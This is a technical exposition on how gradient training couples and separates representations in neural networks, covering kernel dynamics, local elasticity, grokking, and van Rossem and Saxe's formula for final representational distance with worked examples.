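hᵢ · hⱼ + ‖v‖²(xᵢ · xⱼ),

where the first term comes from the decoder's weights and the second from the encoder's. In the original example with orthogonal inputs, it is 7 between A and B and 25.05 between A and itself. B's error therefore moves A's prediction through the decoder even though the encoder doesn't couple the two inputs at all.

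With squared error and a fixed kernel K, the vector e of prediction errors obeys de/dt = −(1/n)Ke. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across inputs that decays at its own constant rate. For two inputs whose kernel matrix has diagonal entries 1 and off-diagonal entries c = 0.9, their shared error decays 19 times as fast as the difference between their errors. The labels determine how much of each pattern is present at the start, but not how fast it decays. Two inputs that are similar under the initial network's kernel therefore stay coupled throughout training, even if their targets are opposite.

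In the rich regime, the kernel changes as the representations change. If h(A) and h(B) turn toward each other, their inner product grows, so later updates that correct the prediction for one input have a larger effect on the prediction for the other.

Representations can move during training even when the encoder's kernel is constant. Every linear encoder with one matrix has a constant kernel, including the small encoder in the earlier tenfold exchange.

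### Local elasticity

One can measure coupling without computing a Jacobian: take a training step on one input and see how much the prediction for another changes. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, used the ratio

S(x, x′) = |f(x′, w⁺) − f(x′, w)| / |f(x, w⁺) − f(x, w)|,

where w⁺ is the weights after a step on x. For small steps and a single output, this is the size of the kernel entry between x′ and x, divided by that of x with itself. They call a network locally elastic if the ratio is large for similar inputs and declines gradually as the inputs grow less alike.

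Their calculation is for a network with one wide hidden layer, random weights and a constant 1 appended to each input. Without a nonlinearity, the ratio for unit inputs is (1 + c)/2. ReLU units multiply this by the fraction of the units active on x that are also active on x′. This lowers the ratio from 0.5 to about 0.33 for orthogonal inputs, and from 0.95 to about 0.85 for inputs with cosine 0.9. A ReLU network can therefore begin to separate similar inputs faster than a linear one, relative to how far each input moves.

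In simulations, He and Su compared the ratio with the distance between two points of the same class, measured along the curved surface the data lay on. On a torus-like curve, the correlation was −0.97 for a ReLU network and −0.48 for a linear one. On a set of boxes, it was −0.92 for the ReLU network and −0.14 for the linear one.

They then tested the coupling on handwritten digits. They trained a network to distinguish a mixture of two digits from other digits, with both digits in the mixture given the same label. They then applied a standard clustering method to the couplings between images in the mixture to try to separate the two digits. The table gives the percentage of images grouped correctly, using the signed, kernel-like version of the measure and squared error, compared with 50% for guessing.

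| Digits | Clustering the pixels | Linear network | ReLU network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 8 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 71.0 | 64.1 |
| 4 and 9 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 63.8 | 69.5 |
| 7 and 9 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 64.6 | 91.3 |
| 5 and 9 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 67.8 | 97.6 |
| 3 and 5 | 69.0 | 69.3 | 71.5 | 75.3 |
| 3 and 8 | 76.5 | 76.1 | 78.8 | 87.4 |

The linear network does about as well as the pixels, as expected, because its kernel contains only inner products of inputs. The nonlinear networks couple images of the same digit more strongly, although no label indicated which images showed the same digit. The size of the gain is harder to judge, because the experiment used the six pairs on which pixel clustering did worst. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, no variant got above 63%, and a small residual network showed little of the effect even on digits. Pre-trained weights worked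 better than random ones, so some of the structure in the kernel comes from training, which a fixed kernel can't explain.

*Envisioning Future Deep Learning Theories* (2021) extended the ratio to several classes by comparing the lengths of the changes in the logits, and reported that it follows semantic similarity in a pre-trained VGG-19, an image classifier. But in *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found that a similar extension, applied to the output probabilities of a ResNet-18, did not separate pairs within a class from pairs across classes. They then replaced the lengths with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much a probability distribution has changed. Coupling within a class was now higher than coupling across classes for every pair of classes they tried, and it stayed roughly constant over training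 while coupling across classes declined. Part of the sharper contrast may come from the measure itself, because the divergence grows with the square of a small change. For equally confident predictions, a ratio of 0.5 becomes 0.25.

In regression, Dan and colleagues found that coupling changed in the opposite direction. When a five-layer network learned to add up the absolute values of 50 numbers, the original ratio rose quickly while the loss was falling, then stayed high. They also showed that a weight penalty alone makes the ratio vary over time in a linear model, whose kernel is constant, so a changing ratio does not prove that the kernel is changing. All these measurements concern predictions, and a hidden layer may couple the same inputs differently. Theorists have nevertheless built models on the assumption that inputs influence each other more strongly within classes. *Neural Collapse*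 describes some of these models, which produce neural collapse as a by-product.

### Addition with a shared embedding table

The coupling is simple enough to write down for an arithmetic task. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) studied why some networks fit their training data early but answer new questions correctly only much later, a delay known as grokking. Their toy network takes two numbers, i and j, looks up a trainable embedding for each, and passes the sum Eᵢ + Eⱼ to a decoder, which must output i + j.

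If neither of two questions repeats a number, the kernel between them is the identity times the count of numbers they share. The questions 6 + 8 and 6 + 7 share one number, so correcting one also moves the other. Two different questions with the same answer, such as 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, never share a number, so the encoder doesn't couple them directly. They approach each other because they have the same target, as free vectors might, but each step also moves embeddings that appear in many other questions.

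Liu and colleagues describe the result with an effective loss, which is simplified to leave out the decoder. It is the average of ‖Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ‖² over pairs of training questions with equal answers, divided by the total squared length of the embeddings. Gradient flow on this loss conserves the total squared length, so the embeddings can't all shrink to zero.

An example with the numbers 0 to 3 shows how this produces correct answers to new questions. Training on 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 pulls E₀ + E₂ toward 2E₁, and training on 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 pulls E₁ + E₃ toward 2E₂. Once both equalities hold exactly, the four embeddings are equally spaced along a line, so E₀ + E₃ equals E₁ + E₂. A decoder that has learned 1 + 2 then also gives the right answer to 0 + 3, which was not in the training set. The sums with equal answers merge while the single embeddings stay apart. Without 2 + 2 in the training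 set, E₃ is unconstrained, so training does not push the network toward the right answer to 0 + 3.

For the ten numbers 0 to 9 there are 55 distinct questions, and the theory predicts that the training set begins to force the regular arrangement once it contains about 40% of them. Trained networks showed a transition at about the same point. Above that point, the predicted time is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero curvature of the effective loss. This curvature rises with more data, so the predicted time falls, and the measured times matched this trend qualitatively.

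Counting equations explains the 40% threshold. Determining ten embeddings up to a shift and a rescaling takes eight independent equations per dimension, and an answer shared by k training questions supplies k − 1. A random 22 of the 55 questions (40%) cover about 13.5 of the 19 possible answers on average, so they supply about 22 − 13.5 = 8.5 equations. For ordinary addition of 53 numbers, the same count gives a threshold of about 8%, so the 40% figure is specific to the ten-number task and doesn't apply to grokking in general.

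Liu and colleagues assume the effective loss instead of deriving it from the real one. Their argument that equal sums must merge also requires a decoder that never gives two different vectors the same output, which excludes flat directions. They acknowledge a related limit: some decoders assign one answer to a whole wedge of the embedding space, which makes Euclidean distance the wrong measure. Timing also matters, since the model memorised the training set when its decoder learned quickly and its embeddings learned slowly. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, the embeddings formed a circle as accuracy on new questions rose, which fits the general idea but doesn't test the equations. In a later account, grokking results from the slow collapse of same-class representations.

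### Shared and opposed gradients in language models

Whether coupling helps depends on the loss gradients gᵢ and gⱼ as well as on the kernel Kᵢⱼ. To first order, a small gradient step on input j lowers the loss on input i in proportion to gᵢ · Kᵢⱼgⱼ, the inner product of their weight gradients. The step lowers both losses if this product is positive, but raises the loss on input i if it is negative.

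Researchers have measured this competition in language models. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) defines destructive interference as

1 − |Σᵢ Δℓᵢ| / Σᵢ |Δℓᵢ|,

where Δℓᵢ is the change in the loss on word fragment i. If one fragment improves by 3 and another worsens by 1, the value is 0.5, and it reaches 1 when gains and losses cancel completely, a state the paper calls zero-sum learning. *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation* splits the cross-entropy gradient into the part that raises the correct logit and the part that lowers the others. During training the two become so opposed that progress along one undoes progress along the other.

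Mutual influence also makes it harder to isolate the effect of a single training example. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) defines an example's influence so that it depends on the other examples in its batch. This dependence disappears only if the examples' weight updates are orthogonal.

Two recent proposals describe how sharing can help training. In the toy model of *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), a network with enough dimensions learns features one after another. If it has to store them in overlapping directions, called superposition, it learns them at nearly equal speeds. Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues, in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, propose that language models generalise because training finds gradients that many examples share, and that these gradients lead to solutions the examples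 also share. They report that this hypothesis accounts for the emergence of circuits, which are groups of weights that together perform an identifiable operation.

These measures concern weights and losses, and two inputs can share a gradient without their representations moving closer. In the linear encoder with two unit inputs, identical gradients g₁ = g₂ are perfectly aligned, yet dD/dt is exactly zero.

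## What fixes the final distance when the output map is learned too

With a frozen decoder, two inputs with the same target can reach equal predictions only if their representations move. A decoder that is also trained can instead become flat between the two representations, so they don't have to move. The final distance therefore depends on how training divides the correction between the encoder and the decoder. Van Rossem and Saxe calculated this division for a single pair of inputs and derived a formula for the final distance between their representations.

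### Two linear maps

Let x₁ and x₂ be the two inputs and dx = x₂ − x₁ their difference, where d denotes a finite difference, not an infinitesimal. A smooth function is nearly linear over a short distance, so the theory approximates the encoder and decoder around the pair's midpoint with matrices D_h and D_y. The representations differ by dh = D_h dx, and the predictions differ by dy = D_y dh. If ȳ is the decoder's output at the midpoint, the two predictions are ȳ − ½dy and ȳ + ½dy.

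Van Rossem and Saxe apply gradient flow to ȳ and the entries of D_h and D_y instead of the network's weights, and they give each of the three its own speed. The speeds of the encoder and decoder, 1/τh and 1/τy, are the effective learning rates, and the architecture enters the theory only through them. Treating these quantities as adjustable parameters is an assumption, which is reasonable if the network is flexible enough to adjust both maps near the pair as freely as if their entries were weights. The equations are then those of a two-layer linear network with a bias, applied to one small region of a network that may be deep and nonlinear.

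For squared error, the average loss of the pair has two parts:

L = ½‖ȳ − ½(y₁ + y₂)‖² + ⅛‖dy − (y₂ − y₁)‖².

The first is the error in the average prediction, which decays exponentially on its own and has no effect on the distance. The second compares the difference between the predictions with the difference between the targets.

If the representations only move straight toward or away from each other, so that dh keeps its direction, three numbers describe the rest of the training. They are the squared representational distance ‖dh‖², the squared distance between the predictions ‖dy‖², and an alignment

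w = dy · (dy − (y₂ − y₁)).

Their equations are as follows, where the two rates absorb a constant factor:

d/dt ‖dh‖² = −(1/τh) ‖dx‖² w

d/dt ‖dy‖² = −w [ (1/τy) ‖dh‖² + (1/τh) ‖dx‖² ‖dy‖²/‖dh‖² ]

dw/dt = −(1/2τy) (3w − ‖dy‖² + ‖y₂ − y₁‖²) ‖dh‖² − (1/2τh) ‖dx‖² (‖dy‖² + w) w/‖dh‖²

In the first equation, the representations move closer when w is positive and apart when it is negative. For example, with a single output and targets 1 apart, w is 0.75 if the predictions are 1.5 apart in the right order, so the representations move closer. If the predictions are only 0.5 apart, w is −0.25 and the representations move apart. For an agreeing pair, w equals ‖dy‖², which is never negative, so within this theory such a pair can't move apart. The factor ‖dx‖² slows the motion of the representations when the inputs are similar, as the shared weights of a linear encoder do.

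The second equation adds the decoder's and the encoder's contributions to the change in the gap between the predictions. The decoder's contribution grows with ‖dh‖², because a change in its slope changes the gap more when the representations are far apart. The encoder's contribution grows with ‖dy‖²/‖dh‖², which I will call the decoder gain. This is the square of the factor by which the decoder stretches the difference between the representations.

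The third equation tracks w, which makes it redundant for an agreeing pair, where w equals ‖dy‖². For other pairs, it determines where training can stop. When w is zero and the representations differ, w stays at zero only if the predictions are exactly as far apart as the targets.

### The conserved quantity

Differentiating the decoder gain with the quotient rule gives

d/dt (‖dy‖²/‖dh‖²) = (1/‖dh‖²) d/dt ‖dy‖² − (‖dy‖²/‖dh‖⁴) d/dt ‖dh‖².

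After substituting the first two equations, the terms that contain τh cancel and only −w/τy is left. The squared distance changes at −‖dx‖²w/τh, which is the same expression multiplied by (τy/τh)‖dx‖². The difference

A_high = ‖dh‖² − (τy/τh) ‖dx‖² ‖dy‖²/‖dh‖²

therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. This is the conservation law of the encoder z = uv, where u² − v² stays constant, with the distance in the role of u² and the rescaled decoder gain in the role of v². The distance and the gain rise together or fall together, and A_high records which of them started out larger.

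The final distance follows in one step. At the end the predictions are as far apart as the targets, so ‖dy‖² can be replaced by ‖y₂ − y₁‖² in the conserved quantity. Multiplying by ‖dh‖² gives a quadratic equation whose only positive solution is

‖dh(∞)‖² = ½A_high + √(¼A_high² + A_low²), with A_low = √(τy/τh) ‖dx‖ ‖y₂ − y₁‖.

A_low depends on the distance between the inputs, the distance between the targets and the ratio of the learning rates. A_high depends on the initial weights. Each is named for the initial weights at which it dominates. If the initial weights are low, A_high is close to zero and the squared distance ends near A_low. Van Rossem and Saxe add that it ends near A_high if the initial weights are high, but this requires A_high to be positive. If the decoder gain far outweighs the distance, A_high is large and negative, and the squared distance ends near A_low²/|A_high|, which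 is small. The distance can be small because a steep decoder can produce different outputs from representations that lie close together.

### Which pairs merge

The table applies the formula with ‖dx‖ = 1 and τy/τh = 1.

| Initial squared distance | Initial decoder gain | A_high | Final squared distance, same target | Final squared distance, targets 1 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.985 |
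| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 1.004 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.303 |

For an agreeing pair, training has to bring ‖dy‖², the product of the squared distance and the gain, to zero. With these constants, both factors fall by the same amount, so the smaller one reaches zero first. In the first row, this is the squared distance, so the pair merges while the decoder still has a gain of 0.03. In the other two rows, the gain reaches zero first. The decoder is then flat along the line between the representations, so training no longer pulls them together.

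Two representations can thus merge only if their targets agree, but agreement isn't enough. If the targets differ, A_low is positive and so is the final distance. If they agree, the squared distance goes to zero only when A_high isn't positive. In their later work on recurrent networks, van Rossem and Saxe state the condition as A_low = 0 and A_high < 0. The squared distance also goes to zero when A_high = 0, but only in proportion to 1/t.

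The ratio of learning rates can also decide whether a pair merges. The pair in the second row stops at 0.0075 when the encoder and decoder learn equally fast. If the encoder learns five times as fast as the decoder, A_high is 0.01 − 5 · 0.0025 = −0.0025, and the same pair merges.

For agreeing pairs the whole path has a closed form. Substituting w = ‖dy‖² and the conserved quantity into the first equation leaves an equation for q = ‖dh‖² alone:

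dq/dt = −(1/τy) q (q − A_high),

q(t) = A_high / [1 + (A_high/q(0) − 1) e^(−A_high t/τy)].

With τy = 1, the first pair in the table has a squared distance of about 0.0018 at t = 50 and 0.0004 at t = 100. The third pair, which starts with large weights, is already at 3.04 by t = 1. Merging from small weights can be slow because its exponential rate is |A_high|/τy.

### What small initial weights do

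Small initial weights have a reputation for producing merger, but a uniform reduction in scale can't turn a pair that stops short into one that merges exactly. This is because multiplying both D_h and D_y by a factor s at the start multiplies the squared distance, the decoder gain and A_high by s², which leaves the sign of A_high unchanged.

It does make the leftover distance small compared with the distances between inputs whose targets differ, because A_low doesn't depend on the initial weights. In the second row of the table, the distance between the agreeing pair falls only from 0.1 to 0.087, while disagreeing inputs that start in the same way end about 1 apart, more than eleven times as far. By most measures of relative distance, the agreeing pair would appear nearly merged, although the two inputs have barely moved closer together.

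In a deep network, the sign of A_high can change because the encoder and the decoder may have different numbers of layers. Van Rossem and Saxe suppose that each layer initially multiplies squared distances by some factor G below 1. If the same rule applies to both halves of a 20-layer network with G = 0.8, equal learning rates and ‖dx‖ = 1, then at layer 5 the initial squared distance is 0.8⁵ = 0.328 and the decoder gain is 0.8¹⁵ = 0.035, so A_high is 0.29 and an agreeing pair stops there. At layer 15 the two values are swapped, so A_high is −0.29 and the pair merges. Smaller weights then help pairs merge in late layers through the sign of A_high, but in early layers they help only by reducing the distance that remains.

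Small weights also remove most of the randomness from the result. Suppose the targets are 1 apart and A_low is 1. If chance puts A_high anywhere between −0.03 and 0.03, the final squared distance lies between 0.985 and 1.015. If A_high can be anywhere between −3 and 3, the range is 0.30 to 3.30, and two runs on the same data may end with very different distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove that the training procedure also determines whether distances agree from run to run in linear autoencoders, which are linear networks trained to reproduce their own inputs. It does so because it selects an invertible map of the representations that the decoder then undoes. However, several of their predictions failed in trained networks outside the assumptions of their theorems, so the result may not extend far beyond the linear case.

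### Tests on two inputs

Van Rossem and Saxe first trained networks on two data points, with inputs −1 and −0.5 and targets 0.6 and 1.6. Their default network had 20 fully connected layers of 500 units with the leaky ReLU activation, a ReLU with a small slope for negative inputs. They also tried convolutional, narrow and shallow networks, networks with skip connections or dropout, and networks with several other activation functions or none. For each network, they measured the three quantities at the layer halfway through and chose τh and τy to fit the curves. The theory fitted the curves from all the networks quite well.

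With two adjustable constants, the equations might fit three smooth curves well even if their form were wrong. As a control, the equations were altered in four ways, and each version was fitted to the default network. The squared error of the original equations was 0.92. Doubling a term raised it to 15.35, squaring w raised it to 16.61, flipping a sign raised it to 2.99, and dropping a term raised it to 5.64. So the good fit does depend on the form of the equations, at least for that network.

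The claim of universality needs qualifying because the experimenters chose the initial scale of the weights separately for each architecture, so that the network would train in the rich regime. The gain parameter ranged from 0.1 with skip connections to 1.7 with the swish activation. The fits support the view that many architectures can follow the same equations when suitably initialised, but don't establish that they do so at their usual settings.

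As expected, the distance and the loss stayed on a plateau before they moved when the default network's initial scale was low, and the plateau disappeared at higher scales. The gain parameters ran only from 0.9 to 1.4, but their effect compounds across layers. For the same random draw, ten layers at 1.4 put the representations about 80 times as far apart as ten layers at 0.9.

The team also tested the formula for the final distance. For each architecture, they averaged the fitted learning rates over 50 runs with the inputs 0.5 apart and the targets 1 apart. They then used these fixed rates to predict the final distance for 25 other combinations, with inputs 0.5 to 1.5 apart and targets 0 to 1 apart. After leaving out runs that did not converge, they report representations similar to the predicted ones. This is better evidence than the fitted curves because the rates were not fitted to the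 new data.

### Four points, blobs and digits

The exclusive-or task, XOR, has four inputs. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) have target 0, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) have target 1. Inputs with the same target are 1.41 apart, while inputs with different targets are 1 apart. If the final distances only reproduced the input distances, the representations of inputs with the same target would end farthest apart.

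Van Rossem and Saxe used the learning rates from the two-point fits to predict that both agreeing pairs would merge at small initial weights and neither would at large ones. The default 20-layer network behaved as predicted. But at the gain parameter they used for small weights, 0.7, each layer roughly halves the length of its input vector, so the four representations start at most about a thousandth as far apart as the inputs. The final distances alone therefore can't show whether training brought a pair together or the pair was close from the start and stayed that way.

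A network with a single hidden layer merged only one of the two pairs. The authors take this as a sign that the theory needs a highly flexible network, and this network cannot merge both pairs and still solve the task. The leaky ReLU gives different outputs for different inputs, so two inputs share a hidden representation only if the weight matrix W maps them to the same vector. Merging (0, 0) with (1, 1) requires W(1, 1) = 0, and merging (1, 0) with (0, 1) requires W(1, −1) = 0. Both hold only if W is zero, but then all four inputs have the same hidden representation and the task is impossible. The network can still solve the task with one merger. If W(1, −1) = 0, for example, the hidden layer depends only on x₁ + x₂, and the decoder has to return 0, 1 and 0 for the sums 0, 1 and 2. In a deeper network, later layers can complete the second merger.

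The next test had 1,800 inputs, each consisting of a 5 × 5 pixel image of a blurred spot and a signal for one of two contexts. The network had to output the spot's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. Two images in the same context that differ only in the irrelevant coordinate form an agreeing pair. The theory therefore predicts that the square of possible positions collapses to a line in each context if the initial weights are small, but remains a square if they are large. Flesch and colleagues had found both arrangements in a two-layer ReLU network in 2022, and van Rossem and Saxe found them again in a five-layer tanh network.

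Images from the first and second contexts can have the same target, so the formula also predicts that their representations should merge, leaving one line in total. At the initial scale used first, two lines remained. The paper attributes the remaining gap to the large difference between inputs from different contexts. This fits the formula. If the encoder stretches all directions equally, A_high is proportional to ‖dx‖², so when A_high is positive, more dissimilar inputs keep a larger leftover distance. Lowering the gain parameter from 0.5 to 0.275 merged the two lines into one.

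The formula fits much less closely on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The team trained a network with four hidden layers 50 times on the full training set and averaged the final distances between the first 100 images. The correlation between these averages and the formula's predictions was 0.703 over all pairs and 0.512 without pairs showing the same digit. Squaring these gives 0.49 and 0.26, so the predictions account for about half of the variation over all pairs and a quarter of it between different digits.

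The lower correlation, 0.512, is also a weaker test of the theory than it might seem. If the targets are the usual vectors with a single 1 for the correct digit, the targets for any two different digits are equally far apart. At small weights, the formula then distinguishes pairs of different digits only by the distance between their images. The correlation would mainly show that digits that look more different end up farther apart, which other theories could also predict.

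### Why pairs don't add up to a data set

The MNIST predictions needed a correction before the comparison because the formula can give distances that are inconsistent with each other. Suppose inputs A, B and C lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, where A and B have the same target and C has a target 1 away. At very small weights and with τy/τh = 1, the formula puts A and B at distance zero but gives C a squared distance of 3 from A and 2 from B. This is impossible, because if A and B are the same point, they must be equally far from C.

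Van Rossem and Saxe dealt with this by replacing each predicted distance with a weighted sum over the predictions for nearby inputs. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary and say it has no theoretical guarantee. They also see no clear way to extend the theory to larger data sets, which they call a significant limitation.

Coupling between inputs is part of the difficulty. In a real network, a third input can move two others unequally and change the slope of the decoder they share, and the two-point equations include neither effect. Still, when a network was trained on the full MNIST set, the learning curves for a randomly picked zero and one had roughly the predicted shape. The team chose these two digits because they look distinct, and reports slightly worse curves for digits that look more alike.

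### Rotation, distance and depth

The formula assumes that dh keeps its direction, which is easy to overlook. The small network with inputs A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1) shows how this assumption can lead to a wrong prediction. For the original weights, ‖dx‖² = 2, the squared distance is 36 and the decoder gain is 0.04. With equal learning rates, A_high is 36 − 0.08 = 35.92, which gives a final distance of 5.99, the same as the full calculation. For the version with the small encoder and large decoder, A_high is 0.36 − 8 = −7.64, so the formula predicts that the two representations merge, but the actual final distance was a little under 0.3.

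The discrepancy comes from the flat direction perpendicular to the decoder's weights. Training preserves the component of dh along this direction and removes the rest, so dh rotates until the two predictions are equal.

This problem matters more for agreeing pairs than for disagreeing ones. A disagreeing pair that starts very close together grows apart along a direction the decoder responds to, so any initial difference in other directions soon becomes a small fraction of the total. An agreeing pair has no such growth to outweigh it, and in a wide layer with few outputs, nearly all of a random initial difference lies in flat directions. The formula's prediction that agreeing pairs merge exactly is therefore most reliable when other inputs, later layers or weight decay act on those flat directions.

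Van Rossem and Saxe tested on MNIST how close representations must be for a linear approximation of each map to hold. They compared the linear term with the next term of the map's Taylor expansion for 1,000 random pairs. After 30 epochs, or passes through the training set, the linear term dominated for nearby representations and became less accurate as the distance grew. This pattern was absent at initialisation but visible after one epoch.

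In the default network, the theory was accurate only in the second half of the layers, where depth had shrunk the initial distances enough. In those layers, the fitted learning rate of the encoder rose with depth and that of the decoder fell. The proposed explanation is that a map with more weights changes faster under gradient descent. Both trends increase τy/τh, which makes A_high more negative and favours merger in later layers. But this ratio can be found only by training the network and then fitting the constants, so the architecture alone isn't enough to predict whether a pair near the threshold will merge.

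The optimiser affects the path of training more than the broad final arrangement. With Adam instead of gradient descent, the theory fitted the two-point curves poorly, especially early in training, but its predictions for XOR, the blobs and MNIST still held well. Adam rescales its steps, so it need not conserve A_high. The results therefore support the general idea that a continuous decoder draws nearby agreeing inputs together, but give little support to the exact formula.

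### Balance between layers in other models

Other solvable models confirm that the balance between layers has lasting effects, although they measure different things. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) derived exact solutions for a minimal model in which the layers' initial variances and learning rates act through conserved quantities. They conclude that linear networks learn features rapidly only from balanced starts, while nonlinear networks can benefit from an imbalance that makes the earlier layers learn faster. Merging a single agreeing pair is a narrower matter than learning features, and it is fast even in a linear network when the decoder gain far exceeds the squared distance. The network with the small encoder moved its representations this way while staying close to its linearisation.

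A more recent model gives a different answer about the initial weights. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study four classes built from two binary properties, such as shape and colour. They measure the cosine between the square-minus-circle difference among red inputs and the same difference among blue inputs. In their linear network with one hidden layer, the final cosine is

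(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)),

where νₓ and ν_y measure how strongly the inputs and the targets depend on particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to their dependence on shape alone. With νₓ = 0.5 and ν_y = 0.08, it is 0.67. The initial scale affects only the maximum that the cosine reaches during training, which approaches 1 as the weights get smaller.

The difference between the two models comes from the decoder. Yang, Saxe and Latham keep it optimal throughout training and penalise the size of its weights. With this penalty, longer representations always lower the loss, so every difference that the targets require keeps growing and its initial size eventually stops mattering. In the two-point theory, training ends as soon as the predictions are right, and A_high still has its initial value. Differences that the targets don't require keep their initial size in Yang, Saxe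 and Latham's model, because an optimal decoder doesn't use them. The two-point formula gives the same result when the decoder learns much faster than the encoder. Inputs whose targets agree then come closer only relative to the others.

The same work gives a reason to doubt universality. It finds that in very wide networks with one hidden layer, a smooth, S-shaped activation function nearly reproduces the linear result, whereas with ReLU the final cosine depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Targets with ν_y = 0 always produce a cosine of 1 in the linear network, but with ReLU, under some further symmetry assumptions, they do so only if νₓ is at most 1. ReLU therefore does more than rescale two learning rates. The theorem covers shallow networks and angles between groups of inputs, so it doesn't contradict the fits to deep networks. However, the failure on XOR also occurred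 in a network with one hidden layer.

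## What drives representations apart

Van Rossem and Saxe point out that when two inputs with different targets have merged representations, those representations must separate before the network can fit both targets. How soon they separate depends on the decoder.

Let a be the signed distance between the representations along one direction, b the slope of the decoder in that direction, and s the difference between the targets. The predictions then differ by ab. For inputs that lie a distance of 1 apart, gradient flow on the error ½(s − ab)² gives

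τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived these equations for a linear network with one hidden layer in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). A merged pair has a = 0, so a initially changes at the rate bs/τ. If the decoder already responds to differences in this direction, the pair separates at once. With b, s and τ all equal to 1, the initial speed is 1. Training keeps a² − b² constant, here at −1, and the pair stops 0.79 apart, which matches the final-distance formula.

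If b is also zero, both rates are zero and the pair stays merged indefinitely, although the error is still ½s². Moving the representations would not change the predictions because the decoder is flat, and tilting the decoder would not change them because the representations coincide.

### Stalling at a saddle

The point a = b = 0 is a saddle, so the loss falls in some directions away from it and rises in others. Close to it, a + b grows as e^(st/τ) while a − b shrinks as e^(−st/τ). Only a pair that starts with exactly a = −b converges to the saddle. Every other pair escapes, but this can take a long time.

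Some pairs pass near the saddle because they start on the wrong side of it. Suppose s = 1, a = 0.5 and b = −0.4, so that the decoder puts the two outputs in the wrong order. The distance falls from 0.5 to 0.3, where the decoder's slope changes sign, and then rises to 1.02. So the representations of two inputs with different targets may move closer together early in training.

To time the escape, let u = ab. The product rule gives τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). Saxe and colleagues assume a = b, which they consider reasonable for small random weights. Then a² + b² = 2u, and

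τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Integrating from a starting value u₀ gives t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]. The network has learned half of the difference when u = s/2, at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

With u₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1, this time is about 1.04 for s = 4 and 3.45 for s = 1, so the network learns the stronger distinction first.

Each tenfold reduction in u₀ delays the halfway point by ln 10/(2s), or 1.15 for s = 1. The climb from 10% to 90% of the final value takes ln 81/(2s), or 2.20 for s = 1, regardless of how small u₀ is. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the plateau without slowing the climb, which is why learning from very small weights looks abrupt.

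The representations keep moving apart during the plateau. For s = 1, the loss falls only from 0.499 to 0.450 between t = 0 and t = 2, but the distance √u grows from 0.03 to 0.23, so a flat loss curve is poor evidence that two representations have stopped separating.

Depth can make the stall much longer. If the prediction difference is a product of three equal factors instead of two, and each still starts at 0.032, the halfway point for s = 1 moves from 3.45 to about 31, because each factor's growth rate near zero is now proportional to its square. But this delay is avoidable. Saxe and colleagues found that a deep linear network's learning time doesn't depend on its depth when the initial weights are random orthogonal matrices.

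In simulations on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 features generated from a five-level binary tree, the formula reasonably approximated the results for both linear networks with small random weights and a network with tanh activations. The researchers caution that the agreement with the tanh network probably depends on the problem.

### Broad distinctions first

With many inputs, different distinctions leave the saddle at different times. In one simulation, a nonlinear network learned the properties of various living things. Its representations first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) later derived this progressive differentiation from the formula for u.

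A small example with four of their items (canary, salmon, oak and rose) and seven properties shows how the derivation works. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. Each item has its own input unit, so the inputs are orthogonal.

The singular value decomposition splits this table of items and properties into modes. A mode pairs a pattern across items with a pattern across properties, and its singular value s measures its strength. The table has four modes:

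| Pattern across canary, salmon, oak, rose | Distinction | s | Half-learned at |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | none | 2.65 | 1.49 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | animal or plant | 1.73 | 2.15 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | canary or salmon | 1 | 3.45 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 | oak or rose | 1 | 3.45 |

If the weights start small and suitably aligned, each mode's strength follows the equation for u independently of the others. The times again use u₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1. An item's coordinate along a mode is √u times the item's entry in that mode's pattern, up to a rotation of the whole space. If u₂ is the current strength of the animal–plant mode and u₃ is that of each of the two finer modes, the squared distance is 2u₃ between canary and salmon and u₂ + u₃ between canary and oak.

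| Time | Canary to salmon | Canary to oak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.39 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.57 | 1.3 |
| End | 1.41 | 1.65 | 1.2 |

The grouping into animals and plants is much clearer halfway through training than at the end. Someone who measured distances at t = 2 would overestimate how strongly the finished network groups the items.

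While the representations of the canary and the salmon are still close, the network attributes some of the canary's properties to the salmon. Its output for "a salmon can fly" rises to about 0.38 near t = 2.6 before returning to 0. Saxe and colleagues call such errors illusory correlations and compare them to children's belief that worms have bones.

A linear network with a single layer shows neither effect, because all its modes approach their final values at the same exponential rate. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes deep linear networks as a tractable model of how depth itself affects learning, because they compute only functions that a single layer can also compute but learn them very differently.

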